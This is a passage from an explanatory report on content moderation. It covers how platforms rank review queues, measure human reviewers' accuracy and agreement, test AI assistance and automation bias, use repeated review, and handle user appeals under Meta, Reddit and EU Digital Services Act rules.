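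A system can also raise a case's priority the longer it waits. In another simulation, each case's priority was its probability of needing escalation plus a weighted term that grew with waiting time. A larger weight meant fewer missed deadlines but slower decisions on urgent cases. The published curves have disguised scales, so they show the direction of these effects but not their size.

### One ranking from many scores

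A platform runs many classifiers, and a score of 0.7 for nudity may not mean the same as 0.7 for hate speech. Facebook at first avoided comparing scores across violations by reserving a fixed amount of reviewer time for each kind, so it responded slowly when one kind surged. It then moved to a single model for all violations, which was better overall but less precise than the specialized classifiers on their own subjects. Tech Brew's *Machine learning moves up the moderation stack* (2020) reports that Facebook began using machine learning to sort the whole queue in November 2020.

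Avadhanula and colleagues describe the system that followed. It uses a bandit algorithm, which learns from the results of its own choices and sometimes makes a choice mainly for what it will learn. The algorithm works in four steps:

1. It divides each classifier's scores into ranges. For each range it estimates a multiplier that turns the score into the severity reviewers have found in such posts, with innocent posts counting as zero.
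2. It adds a margin to the multiplier, which is larger when reviewers have seen few such posts.
3. It takes the highest of a post's rescaled scores as the estimate of its severity.
4. When a reviewer decides, it corrects the multipliers. It updates them every five minutes and gives older decisions less weight.

Suppose a well-tested nudity classifier gives a post a score of 0.8, with a multiplier of 0.5 and a margin of 0.05. The estimate is (0.5 + 0.05) × 0.8 = 0.44. A new rule gives another post a score of 0.5, with a multiplier of 0.6 and a margin of 0.6, so the estimate is (0.6 + 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.6. Reviewers see the second post first, partly because nobody yet knows how good the rule is. If they keep finding that the posts it flags are innocent, its multiplier and margin fall and the rule stops influencing the queue.

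This was useful after the final of the European football championship, when people posted racist abuse at Black players using emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Meta quickly wrote a rule to detect those emojis in discussions of football, and the bandit learned from reviewers' decisions how much to rely on it. Retraining the existing classifiers would have taken longer.

Once it has the severity, the system ranks posts by how fast their integrity value is changing, so a post that is spreading now goes ahead of one that will spread slowly. Meta tested this against the single model from 9 to 20 August 2021. Reviewers handled about 964,000 cases under the new system and 1.18 million under the old. Integrity value rose by 13% with the same reviewer capacity. Meta estimated that the old system would have needed 780,000 more hours of work a year to match this, or about 430 more full-time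 reviewers.

The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true effect could be close to zero. The measure also depends on Meta's own predictions of views and doesn't include wrongful removals. Meta dropped Dari, Pashto and Urdu from the test partway through because of world events, so the result excludes the markets where a crisis was under way.

### Waiting to see what spreads

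Predicted views are the weakest part of any such ranking. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) compares three rules from the industry. LinkedIn has ranked posts by the probability of a violation alone. Meta has multiplied this probability by the views in the most recent period. The QUEST researchers considered a third rule, which multiplies the probability by all the views still expected.

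A small example shows how the last two can go wrong. Every hour, one text post and one video enter the queue, and reviewers have time for only one item. A text post does 2 units of harm an hour for five hours. A video does 3 units in its first hour. After that, half of the videos do no more harm, and the other half go viral and do 6 units an hour for four more hours. Nobody can tell in the first hour which videos will go viral.

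A new video ranks above a new text post both by current harm (3 to 2) and by total expected harm (15 to 10), so reviewers see only videos, and each text post does its full 10 units of harm. If reviewers instead leave every new video for an hour and then review it only if it has gone viral, each video does 3 units of harm. Half of the reviewing time is then free for new text posts, which do 5 units of harm on average. Total harm falls from 10 units an hour to 8.

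Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a practical rule:

priority = probability of a violation × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, up to a cap)

The cap keeps reviewers from spending time today on a post that might conceivably reach a hundred million people. If the post starts to spread, a reviewer can still catch it tomorrow. Capped numbers are also much easier to predict, because a few extremely popular posts no longer dominate the errors.

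The researchers tested the rule on the daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos, with enough reviewers to check between 1% and 20% of the queue. It led to at least 3.6% fewer views of policy-violating videos than the better existing rules, and it could match those rules' results with 11% to 20% fewer reviews. The second percentage is larger because the last reviews of the day prevent little harm, so it takes many of them to make up a small difference in views.

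The view counts were real, but the researchers gave each video a random probability of breaking a rule, from 0 to 1 and unrelated to its popularity. On a real platform, though, outrage may make harmful posts spread faster. The gain was smaller in a simulation of advertisements. A version given the future view counts did far better than any of the practical rules, so much of the remaining harm comes from not knowing what will go viral.

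These rankings also inherit the classifier's errors. If a classifier underrates attacks on one group, those attacks wait longest unless the ranking corrects for the error. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) tested comment classifiers whose accuracy varied considerably with the group a comment was about, and proposes a ranking that accounts for such errors. Platforms can also shorten the queue by automating more decisions. According to Social Media Today, LinkedIn automatically decides about 10% of its queued content, with what it says is better precision than a typical reviewer's.

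### Deciding whether to add a case at all

A platform can also keep the queue short by sending fewer posts to it when it is busy. Lykouris and Weng built a mathematical model of this problem, in which time passes in short periods and the platform makes three decisions:

1. When a post arrives, software provisionally leaves it up or removes it.
2. The platform decides whether to add the post to the queue.
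3. When a reviewer is free, the platform picks a waiting post. The reviewer learns how harmful it really is and corrects the provisional decision if it was wrong.

Software can detect only a post's type, such as "video with a borderline nudity score". Posts of the same type can differ in their true harm per period, c, which is negative for posts that do good. Each type has a lifetime ℓ, the number of periods for which people view the post. If nobody reviews a post, leaving it up causes an average loss of r<sup>O</sup> per period (the harm done by bad posts of that type), and removing it causes an average loss of r<sup>R</sup> per period (the benefit lost from good posts of that type). Software chooses the option with the smaller loss, r, so the loss over the post's lifetime is r × ℓ.

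Their rule, BACID, adds a post to the queue when

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The left side is the loss that a review could prevent. Q stands in for the delay that one more post would cause to others. β converts one into the other, and Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(Kℓ<sub>max</sub>), where K is the number of types and ℓ<sub>max</sub> the longest lifetime.

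For example, when the rule is applied to the two kinds of post from the discussion of fixed thresholds, each with a lifetime of 100 periods, β is about 0.07.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per period, c | +0.1 (50%) or −0.1 (50%) | +5 (60%) or −5 (40%) |
| Loss per period if left up, r<sup>O</sup> | 0.05 | 3 |
| Loss per period if removed, r<sup>R</sup> | 0.05 | 2 |
| Smaller of the two, r | 0.05 | 2 |
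| β × r × ℓ | 0.35 | 14.1 |

BACID adds a low-stakes post to the queue only if no other low-stakes post is waiting, and a high-stakes post only if no more than 14 high-stakes posts are waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, BACID multiplies each type's queue length by its review speed and picks the oldest post from the type with the highest result.

To judge the rule, Lykouris and Weng measure its regret. They start with its average loss per period compared with someone who knows the truth about every post. No platform with limited staff could match that, so they subtract the loss of an idealized one whose reviewers decide instantly but have limited capacity, which it must balance against new cases within every window of w periods. Ignoring constant factors, they prove that

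average regret of BACID ≤ w√(Kℓ<sub>max</sub>) + K

The square root comes from balancing two losses. Posts that are never reviewed add at most w/β to the regret, a bound that shrinks as β grows. Posts that wait add an amount roughly proportional to K × β × ℓ<sub>max</sub>, because BACID stops admitting posts of a given type once that type's queue reaches the limit. The chosen β makes both amounts grow with √(Kℓ<sub>max</sub>).

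Simpler policies do worse when posts live long. Lykouris and Weng consider a case where one post arrives every period and the reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. Leaving everything to software has a regret of at least rℓ/2, and sending everything to the reviewer has a regret of at least rℓ/6, since the queue grows until posts expire before anyone reads them. Both minimums are proportional to the lifetime ℓ, so they quadruple if posts live four times as long, while the main term in BACID's bound only doubles. In another case they construct, every fixed rule in a broad class has a regret of at least √ℓ<sub>max</sub>/6, so no such rule can improve on square-root growth in general.

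In the main simulation, an average of 0.6 posts arrived per period. Reviewers could finish 0.45 posts per period for 4,000 periods, then only 0.1 per period for the next 1,000, as if most had gone home. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for post lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods. The five policies compared with it, including one that adjusted to the known staffing levels but ignored the actual queue length, had much higher regret. The simulated posts followed the model's own assumptions, such as a constant harm per period and a known lifetime, so the results are better evidence for the mathematics than for how BACID would perform on a live platform.

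The assumption that reviewers are always right matters more. Suppose they misjudge a share e of the high-stakes posts. A review then leaves an average loss of 5e per period, so it saves 2 − 5e instead of 2. With 10% errors it saves 1.5, and the queue limit should fall from 14 to 10. With 40% errors it saves nothing, because software alone is also wrong 40% of the time. BACID would keep filling the queue with these posts, delaying others that a reviewer could get right. Subtracting the reviewers' expected loss from r would fix the rule, but the platform must first measure how often reviewers are wrong on each type of post.

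Two later models develop the idea. *Queue & AI* (2026) allows for imperfect reviewers. Its threshold for review rises as reviewers get busier and falls when their reviews are more effective. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) considers an LLM that can answer questions or pass them to experts. Its method compares the expected penalty for a wrong answer with the full penalty for adding a case to the queue, including later delays. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 2 for an extra case, the LLM should send experts any question it has less than an 80% chance of answering correctly. When congestion raises the penalty for an extra case to 6, the cutoff drops to 40%.

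They tested this on mathematics and medical exam questions, not on moderation. Accounting for the queue made no difference when the experts finished each question before the next arrived, but it became essential when the experts fell behind. Like Lykouris and Weng, they assume the experts are always right.

### A queue to prevent wrongful removals

Most of these rankings aim to catch harmful posts quickly. Meta's cross-check system, which began in 2013, instead aims to avoid removing posts by mistake. When software or a reviewer flags a post from certain accounts, Meta has it reviewed again before removing it. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* (2024) describes two tracks. One covers a list of accounts, which had about 660,000 entries in October 2021. The list includes politicians, journalists, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers, who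 are included partly "to protect revenue". The other track is open in principle to any user and ranks posts by the risk of a harmful mistake, based on the sensitivity of the topic, the severity of the penalty, the chance that the flag is wrong, the predicted reach and the sensitivity of the account.

In 2021 the two tracks together handled several thousand cases a day, out of millions of posts that Meta acted on. Regional staff usually do the first review of a post from a listed account, and if they think it breaks a rule, a more senior team decides. Most employees could add an account to the list until September 2020, but since then only a designated group can.

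The Oversight Board criticized the system in December 2022. It found that posts from listed accounts stayed up for more than five days on average while they waited for review, and that the programme seemed designed more for Meta's business interests than for human rights. The delay is harmful because listed accounts tend to have large audiences. If a post has an 80% chance of breaking a rule and gets 200,000 views a day, it would come down at once if it were an ordinary user's, but five days of waiting mean 800,000 expected views of rule-breaking content.

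Meta replied that cross-check applies the same rules to everyone and only adds reviews to catch mistakes in applying them. It promised to set deadlines for decisions, to use reviewers who know the language and region wherever possible, and to explore letting civil society groups nominate accounts. Deadlines would reduce the harm from waiting but would not address the objection about business interests, which concerns who gets the extra review. The second track addresses it better because an unknown user's post can qualify, although being on the list still raises the rank of an account's posts.

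Depending on factors such as views and potential harm, Meta asks several reviewers to judge some other posts and goes with the majority. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. But when the queue is already too long, getting two extra opinions on one post leaves two other posts unread. The vote also helps much less if the reviewers all misread the post for the same reason.

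## How accurate are human reviewers, and does AI help or mislead them?

Human review is worthwhile only if reviewers are usually right, but platforms publish little about how often they are. When the Oversight Board (2022) asked Meta how accurately its reviewers enforced its ban on praising dangerous organizations, Meta gave only a partial answer.

Platforms usually measure a reviewer's accuracy with audits. A more expert reviewer judges a sample of finished cases again, and accuracy is the share of cases in which the two verdicts match. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* says the company regularly audits a sample of decisions, partly to find gaps in its rules, because two reviewers can decide differently when a rule is not specific enough.

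As with classifiers, a single accuracy score can hide which kinds of errors a reviewer makes. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google queue in which about 90% of user reports were unfounded. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 such reports are valid. One reviewer misses 50 violations and removes nothing by mistake, while another misses five and wrongly removes 45 posts. Both are 95% accurate, so an audit needs to report missed violations and wrongful removals separately.

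Small audits are also noisy. If a reviewer is right 95% of the time and an auditor checks 100 random cases, the score will usually fall between 91% and 99%. That reviewer would miss a 95% accuracy target in 38% of such audits by chance. A target can also encourage reviewers to guess what the auditor would say instead of applying the rule.

### Agreement between reviewers

When there is no expert verdict to compare with, researchers measure how often reviewers agree with one another. Here are the verdicts of two reviewers on the same 100 posts:

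| | B: violation | B: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: violation | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: no violation | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 posts, which sounds good. But if each had picked ten posts at random, they would still have agreed on about 82%, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

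In the example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two reviewers.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference for rare violations. The native speakers who labelled tweets for Tonneau and colleagues agreed more than 97% of the time on whether a tweet was a scam and whether it contained adult content. But Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams, which were rare and harder to label consistently. Kappa was 0.50 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. It averaged 0.67 for separating violent from non-violent hate, ranging from 0.45 to 0.79 depending on the language.

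Kappa also depends on who labels the posts and which posts they label. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of its authors judged whether Bluesky posts were safe and reached a kappa of 0.81. They presumably shared an understanding of the rules, and their set included some plainly harmless posts. Moderators who share less of that understanding and work through a queue of borderline cases would probably agree less.

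When two reviewers disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared the verdicts of Bluesky's moderation service and two of the paper's authors on whether posts were rude. Any two of the three agreed on 83% to 92% of posts, which implies an average error rate of at least 4% to 8.5%, depending on the pair.

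High agreement among reviewers doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because they can agree on the wrong answer. In one Oversight Board case, two reviewers each decided that a news outlet's post broke the rule against praising dangerous organizations, although the rule allowed news reporting. Meta couldn't explain why, because it doesn't require reviewers to record their reasons. One possible cause is its instruction to remove a post when the author's intention is unclear. Reviewers who follow the same instruction will tend to make the same mistakes.

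### How often moderators are right

The most recent figures come from *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, for which annotators checked posts that Bluesky's service had labelled as harmful. They agreed that the post was unsafe for 75.5% of posts with labels that people oversee and 90.3% of posts with automated labels. This difference doesn't show that software is better than people at the same job, because the automated system handles visual content while people handle subjects such as threats and intolerance. Among the labels that people oversee, agreement was higher for threats, at 89%. The check included only posts that the service had labelled, so it doesn't measure what moderators missed.

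*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals by volunteer moderators and bots in 24 Reddit communities, mostly political or controversial ones. About 13.5% of these actions were on comments that one moderator had approved and another had removed. Just over half of the disputed actions came from disagreements between people, and the rest from disagreements involving at least one bot. Trolling made up nearly 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones, perhaps because a commenter's intent is hard to judge.

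These figures don't show how often two moderators would disagree if both judged every comment. There were only about 1.15 actions per comment, so most comments were never reviewed a second time. When one person overruled another, the second had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But the gap is small for volunteers who may serve for years, and a senior moderator's decision may stand even if it is wrong.

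Studies of professional moderators are rarer. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 working moderators at Snapchat to judge English posts from a public dataset. Without any help, the most accurate moderator matched the dataset's labels 92% of the time and the least accurate 73%. But 90% of the posts were labeled hateful, so answering "violation" every time would have scored 90%. Moderators with low scores must have cleared many posts labeled hateful. Some of those decisions may not be errors, because the moderators applied Snapchat's rules while the labels came from crowd workers.

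### When AI gives advice

Platforms can show reviewers a score, a suggested verdict, highlighted words or an explanation. The main danger is that reviewers will follow the machine's advice even when they would have done better alone, a tendency called automation bias.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested whether AI helps or misleads people, using 450 crowd workers in Germany who acted as users reporting illegal posts. Each saw a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose which provision of German law each illegal post broke. One group got a single AI suggestion with a short reason, another got AI arguments for and against several provisions, and a third got no help. For the two groups with help, the AI was right about one illegal post and, by design, wrong about the other.

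| Help from the AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 87% | 46% |
| Arguments for and against | 82% | 74% |

By these figures, the single suggestion improves results overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The true threshold may be higher, since the five-point difference in the middle column could be due to chance. The single suggestion had a clearer advantage in speed, with a median of 204 seconds per decision against 236. The AI's most harmful errors were near misses, such as suggesting the law on incitement to crime when the post broke the law on hate speech. Few people were misled by suggestions unrelated to the post.

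Whether people and AI together do better than either alone depends on how they share the work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had crowd workers fact-check 1,918 AI-written sentences. The task was fact-checking rather than moderation, but the experiment tested many more kinds of help than the moderation studies did. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The researchers then used the majority verdict of several people for the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, and kept the AI's verdict for the rest. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, because on those 280 sentences the people were right 71% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

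Next, they divided crowd workers from the same pool into ten groups and showed nine of them different versions of the AI's output for the uncertain sentences. Without help, individuals were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. No other kind of help improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. When the AI was right, people who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% without help, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. The evidence alone helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this kind of help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

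By a later round, the same pool of workers had gained practice, and the average person was right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences without help. Evidence no longer improved their results on the uncertain sentences, and showing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made those results worse. A platform that tests an assistant on new reviewers may therefore get a result that doesn't hold for experienced ones.

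Explanations of offensive posts had similarly mixed effects in an older experiment. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) asked 454 crowd workers to judge 30 posts, including 20 chosen because a classifier had misjudged them. Some workers saw explanations of the stereotype a post implied, or of why it was harmless. Explanations by experts raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points, but those from GPT-3.5 raised it by only 2.4. For one post that GPT-3.5 wrongly called harmless, the share of correct answers fell from 55% to 40%.

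The workers who saw GPT-3.5's explanations were right 77% of the time overall, while the explanations were right 83% of the time, so the workers did worse than the AI would have done alone. They followed some of the wrong explanations and rejected some of the correct ones. Even workers who saw only correct explanations were right just 80% of the time.

Results from other tasks conflict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that an LLM's suggestions influenced crowd workers' labels on subjective questions, though it notes that specialists might be harder to sway. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal cases, people with an AI assistant generally did better than either people or the AI alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

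### Advice to working moderators

The Snapchat experiment suggests that professionals are harder to mislead. Each of the 25 moderators judged 800 posts without help, 800 with a general statement of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the offending words highlighted and tagged (for example, as the target or as a dehumanizing comparison). The general statement did not change their speed, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. Highlighting saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18 seconds. Nine moderators became significantly faster and three slower.

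Neither kind of help changed accuracy significantly, even on the 10% of posts that were harmless but that the display presented as violations. The 25 moderators each reviewed 80 such posts, so they had about 2,000 chances to follow bad advice. However, the help was unusually good because Calabrese and colleagues took the explanations from the dataset instead of generating them with the best available model, which was too often wrong. Moderators might also have grown more careless if they had used the system for months.

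Google reports a larger benefit from a live queue. For two weeks, an LLM highlighted words that might break a rule, and Thomas and colleagues compared the reviewers' decisions with the same people's decisions from the previous two weeks. Recall rose by 9 percentage points and precision by 11, with no significant change in the time per case. However, only volunteers took part and there was no control group, so easier cases, more practice or the volunteers' enthusiasm could explain some of the improvement.

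Together, the experiments support showing reviewers the relevant passage or outside evidence without the AI's verdict, especially for posts sent to a person because the software was unsure. A platform can check for automation bias by occasionally inserting cases with known answers and wrong AI advice, as Sekwenz and colleagues did.

### Missing context, training and distress

Reviewers make some errors because their screens leave out context. On Bluesky, annotators agreed with the service's labels on 91% of posts that started a conversation but only 71.5% of replies. Replies are harder to judge without the post they answer, although they may also contain more borderline remarks.

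Thomas and colleagues had the same problem when they checked 500 verdicts by Google's reviewers. The researchers saw only the comments, without the surrounding conversations that the reviewers had seen. Of the comments that reviewers had cleared, the researchers judged 77% to be harmless and 8% to be violations, and could not decide on the other 15%. One undecided comment was "Shoot that dirtbag horse!", which could be a threat or a remark about a video game. The 8% is not a reliable error rate either, because the researchers had no training as reviewers.

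In its reply to the Oversight Board about cross-check, Meta said that reviewing content in its original language is critical to accuracy, but that it sometimes has to rely on translation tools. It also said that it had not given the decisions that depend most on context to larger groups of reviewers, because quality and consistency would suffer. It gave no figures for either claim.

Training and practice probably make reviewers more accurate. According to Meta's *How review teams are trained*, new reviewers spend at least 80 hours with a live instructor and then practise on a copy of the review system. The crowd workers in the fact-checking experiment improved by more than seven percentage points between the first round and the last, although some of that gain may have come from less capable workers dropping out.

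There is less evidence on time pressure. Snapchat moderators' average time per post ranged from 7 to 45 seconds, but Calabrese and colleagues didn't test whether the faster moderators made more mistakes. In the *BiasX* experiment, explanations raised the median time from about 11 seconds to 15. People who saw only the name of the targeted group slowed down just as much without becoming more accurate, so extra time was not enough by itself. An experiment that gave moderators different time limits for the same posts would give better evidence.

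Distress and fatigue probably also affect reviewers' judgment sometimes, since they spend their working days looking at violence and abuse. But research on the subject tends to measure harm to the reviewers themselves. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), for example, examines moderators' mental health, and one of its two studies compares just 19 moderators with 26 people in technology support or data labelling. Such harm is reason enough to protect moderators, but the research doesn't show how many wrong decisions distress causes.

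Meta's reviewers can blur images, turn them black and white and mute videos. *HateBuffer* (2025) proposes changing the wording of hate speech before moderators read it. Such tools could prevent errors by reducing fatigue, but they could also cause errors by hiding details that reviewers need to decide a case. Platforms that introduce these tools should therefore measure reviewers' accuracy as well as their well-being.

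### Second and third opinions

A platform can also reduce errors by asking more than one reviewer. If three reviewers are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

If the platform asks the third reviewer only when the first two disagree, it reaches the same verdict as it would with three votes every time, but needs only about 2.26 reviews on average.

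A majority vote improves accuracy less when reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose all reviewers get the same 10% of posts wrong, perhaps because they don't know a slang word. If each reviewer is right on 85% of posts overall, each is right on about 94.4% of the other posts. A majority of three is then right on about 99% of those, or about 89% of all posts. Adding reviewers would not help much, because accuracy could not exceed 90%.

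In the fact-checking experiment, individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about 5.5 ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If errors had been independent and the sentences equally difficult, the majority of five ratings would have been right about 90% of the time. Most of the expected gain disappeared because people tended to get the same sentences wrong.

A second reviewer should therefore improve accuracy more if they have a different background or different information from the first. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer also helps, because they might otherwise follow it.

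Meta's voting system, Dynamic Multi Review, runs alongside cross-check. It requires more reviews if, for example, a post is spreading fast or may involve sexual exploitation or a dangerous organization. This makes sense because an extra review takes about the same work for every post, while the harm from a mistake grows with the audience.

Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says that Meta asked the board in March 2025 how to extend cross-check's protection to more users, and invested further in Dynamic Multi Review as a result. The most sensitive posts, such as those about activism and journalism, stay with specialists. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States have fallen by more than 75% since the company began its efforts to reduce them. But Meta had also narrowed its automatic searches in January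 2025, and it doesn't say how much of the fall came from repeated review. Meta describes the system only in general terms, arguing that details would help people evade it, so outsiders can't work out how much accuracy the extra votes add.

Platforms can also use software to choose which decisions need a second review. Thomas and colleagues ran an LLM on 80,000 verdicts, and it disagreed with Google's reviewers on 7.4% of them. The researchers examined 400 of these disagreements and sided with the LLM in 34% to 49% of cases, depending on the rule. A second review is much more likely to find a mistake among these disagreements than in a random sample, but checking only disagreements misses mistakes that the reviewer and the LLM both made.

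All of these schemes need reviewers with time to spare. After Meta wrongly removed the news outlet's Urdu post, software put it in another queue for removals that might be mistakes. In mid-2022, fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers were assigned to that queue, and all of them also had other work. They did not reach the post because it ranked too low.

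## What happens when a user appeals to the platform?

A platform's own second reviews catch only the mistakes it thinks to look for, but an appeal lets the user point out others. The process begins with a notice telling the user about the decision, and it usually ends with one further decision by the same company.

### Appealing to Meta

When Meta removes a post from Facebook or Instagram, it tells the author which policy the post broke. If Meta removed the post because a government reported that it broke local law, the notice gives more detail about that, according to Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025).

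After a first violation of most Meta policies, the user can either appeal or take a short online exercise about the rule. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) explains that the exercise removes the strike and any resulting restrictions. Meta offers the exercise once every 12 months and excludes the most severe violations.

More than 2.6 million Facebook users started the exercise between 12 January and 10 April 2025. Over 80% of them filled in a survey, and over 35% of those respondents said that Meta had misunderstood their post. At least 700,000 people therefore took the exercise even though they thought Meta was wrong, so the number of appeals understates how many users disagree with a decision.

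If the user appeals, the post stays hidden while a reviewer looks at it again. According to Meta's *Appealed content* (2022), the post stays down if the reviewer agrees with the removal. If the reviewer disagrees, another reviewer makes the final decision, so restoring a post takes two reviewers.

Suppose each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A single reviewer would restore 10% of the appealed posts that broke a rule and reject the appeals of 10% of those that didn't. Meta's procedure would restore only 1% of the rule-breaking posts, but it would reject the appeals of 19% of the others. The extra step reduces the total number of errors only if more than half of the appealed posts broke a rule.

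Meta doesn't say whether the second reviewer can see the first verdict, which might influence their decision. The company uses people and software to process appeals, and it may not review all of them in busy periods. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) gives a median time of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint in the first half of 2025. A quick decision helps someone posting about the news, but it doesn't show whether a person was involved.

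If an appeal succeeds, Meta restores the content and removes the strike. Otherwise, the user may be able to take the case to the Oversight Board or, in the EU, to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

In 2022 Meta did not accept appeals about violations with "extreme safety concerns", such as child exploitation imagery. In the first half of 2025, however, it counted about 30,000 complaints in the EU from Instagram users whose posts it had removed under its rules on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity.

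Users contest some decisions far more often than others. The table shows Instagram's restrictions in the EU in that half-year. Some complaints concern earlier decisions, so the rates are approximate.

| Restriction | Number | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account terminated | 43.7 million | 11.9 million | 272 |
| Unpaid post removed | 14.3 million | 1.5 million | 104 |
| Post demoted after a fact-check | 68,366 | 4,871 | 71 |
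| Post demoted for another listed reason | 3.0 million | 767 | 0.25 |

Most people mind losing some reach less than losing a post, but that can hardly explain a difference this large. People whose posts Meta demoted after a fact-check complained nearly 300 times as often as people whose posts it demoted for other reasons. Most people in the second group probably never realized that Meta had demoted their posts.

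### Appealing to volunteers on Reddit

On Reddit, the volunteers who run a community can ban people from it, and they also hear the appeals. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) studied how they do this. Reddit requires moderators to let users appeal. The banned user gets a message, and their first message to the moderators counts as the appeal, whatever it says.

Moderators then look into the case. They often want to know whether the user understands the community's rules and has reflected on what happened, so an appeal can be a request for a second chance as well as a claim that the ban was a mistake. A typical exchange in the study had five messages, two of them from moderators.

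Appealing to the moderators lets users talk to a person, as many of them want, but the moderators who hear the appeal belong to the team that imposed the ban. People see an appeal as less fair when the original decision-maker hears it, according to research cited in *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021). Users may also get no reply. In r/pics, a picture-sharing community with over 29 million members, moderators replied to only 60% of the 438 appeals that went through the ordinary process during one study.

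### When the platform rejects a report

People who report a post can also appeal the outcome. If Meta leaves the post up, it tells them and offers another review. In the EU, Instagram received about 515,000 of these complaints about unpaid posts and about 685,000 about users in the first half of 2025.

Appeals used to be the weakest part of the moderation system. In *Room for Improvement*, Meyer and Pershan (2022) compared appeals on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter and found that the platforms most needed to improve how they informed people who had flagged content and let them contest the result.

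A right to appeal is of little use if people don't understand the form. In the second half of 2025, Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, received 153 appeals from people who had reported something. It classified 144 as invalid because they didn't contest a past decision, some of them being new reports. It approved one of the remaining nine. In the same period, Tumblr users filed more than 8,000 appeals against restrictions on their own posts or accounts.

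Delay can also matter more to the person who reports a post than to its author. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes a journalist whose face appeared under a bullseye in two Instagram posts. Meta reviewed the threats only after she complained to employees she knew. Someone without such contacts would have had to rely on the ordinary reporting system, which had not caught either post.

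### What the law requires

Article 17 of the DSA requires platforms to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must identify the restriction, the facts behind it and the law or rule that the platform applied. It must also state whether the platform used automation and explain how the user can contest the decision.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to provide a free electronic complaint system, which users can access for at least six months after they are notified of a decision. They can challenge removals, demotions, payment restrictions, account closures and rejected reports of illegal content. The platform must give reasons for its answer and tell the user about options for challenging it outside the company. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which may not be fully automated. Article 20 does not apply to small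 companies.

The article doesn't specify how much a person must do, and it doesn't require a different reviewer from the first time. Someone who spends a few seconds approving each machine verdict is involved in every decision, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that this person would approve many wrong verdicts.

The two articles depend on each other. GFF, a German civil rights organization, argues in a complaint about Instagram that users often can't tell why a platform removed a post or suspended an account. Without knowing the reason, they can hardly argue that the decision was wrong.

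In October 2025 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram don't let users challenge decisions effectively. According to EUbusiness, the Commission objected that users did not appear to be able to explain themselves or provide evidence when they appealed. The Commission's announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), also criticizes how Meta lets users report illegal content.

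An appeal form that gives users no space to explain their post has a serious defect, because moderation errors often come from missing context. The first reviewer may not have known that the user quoted an insult to criticize it, or belongs to the group that has reclaimed a slur. If the user can't explain this on the form, the second reviewer lacks the same information and is likely to make the same mistake.

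Commission officials also said they had hundreds of complaints about Meta's platforms and that people whose Facebook pages were blocked had difficulty appealing, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*. Meta could reply to the findings before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Kroet, 2025).

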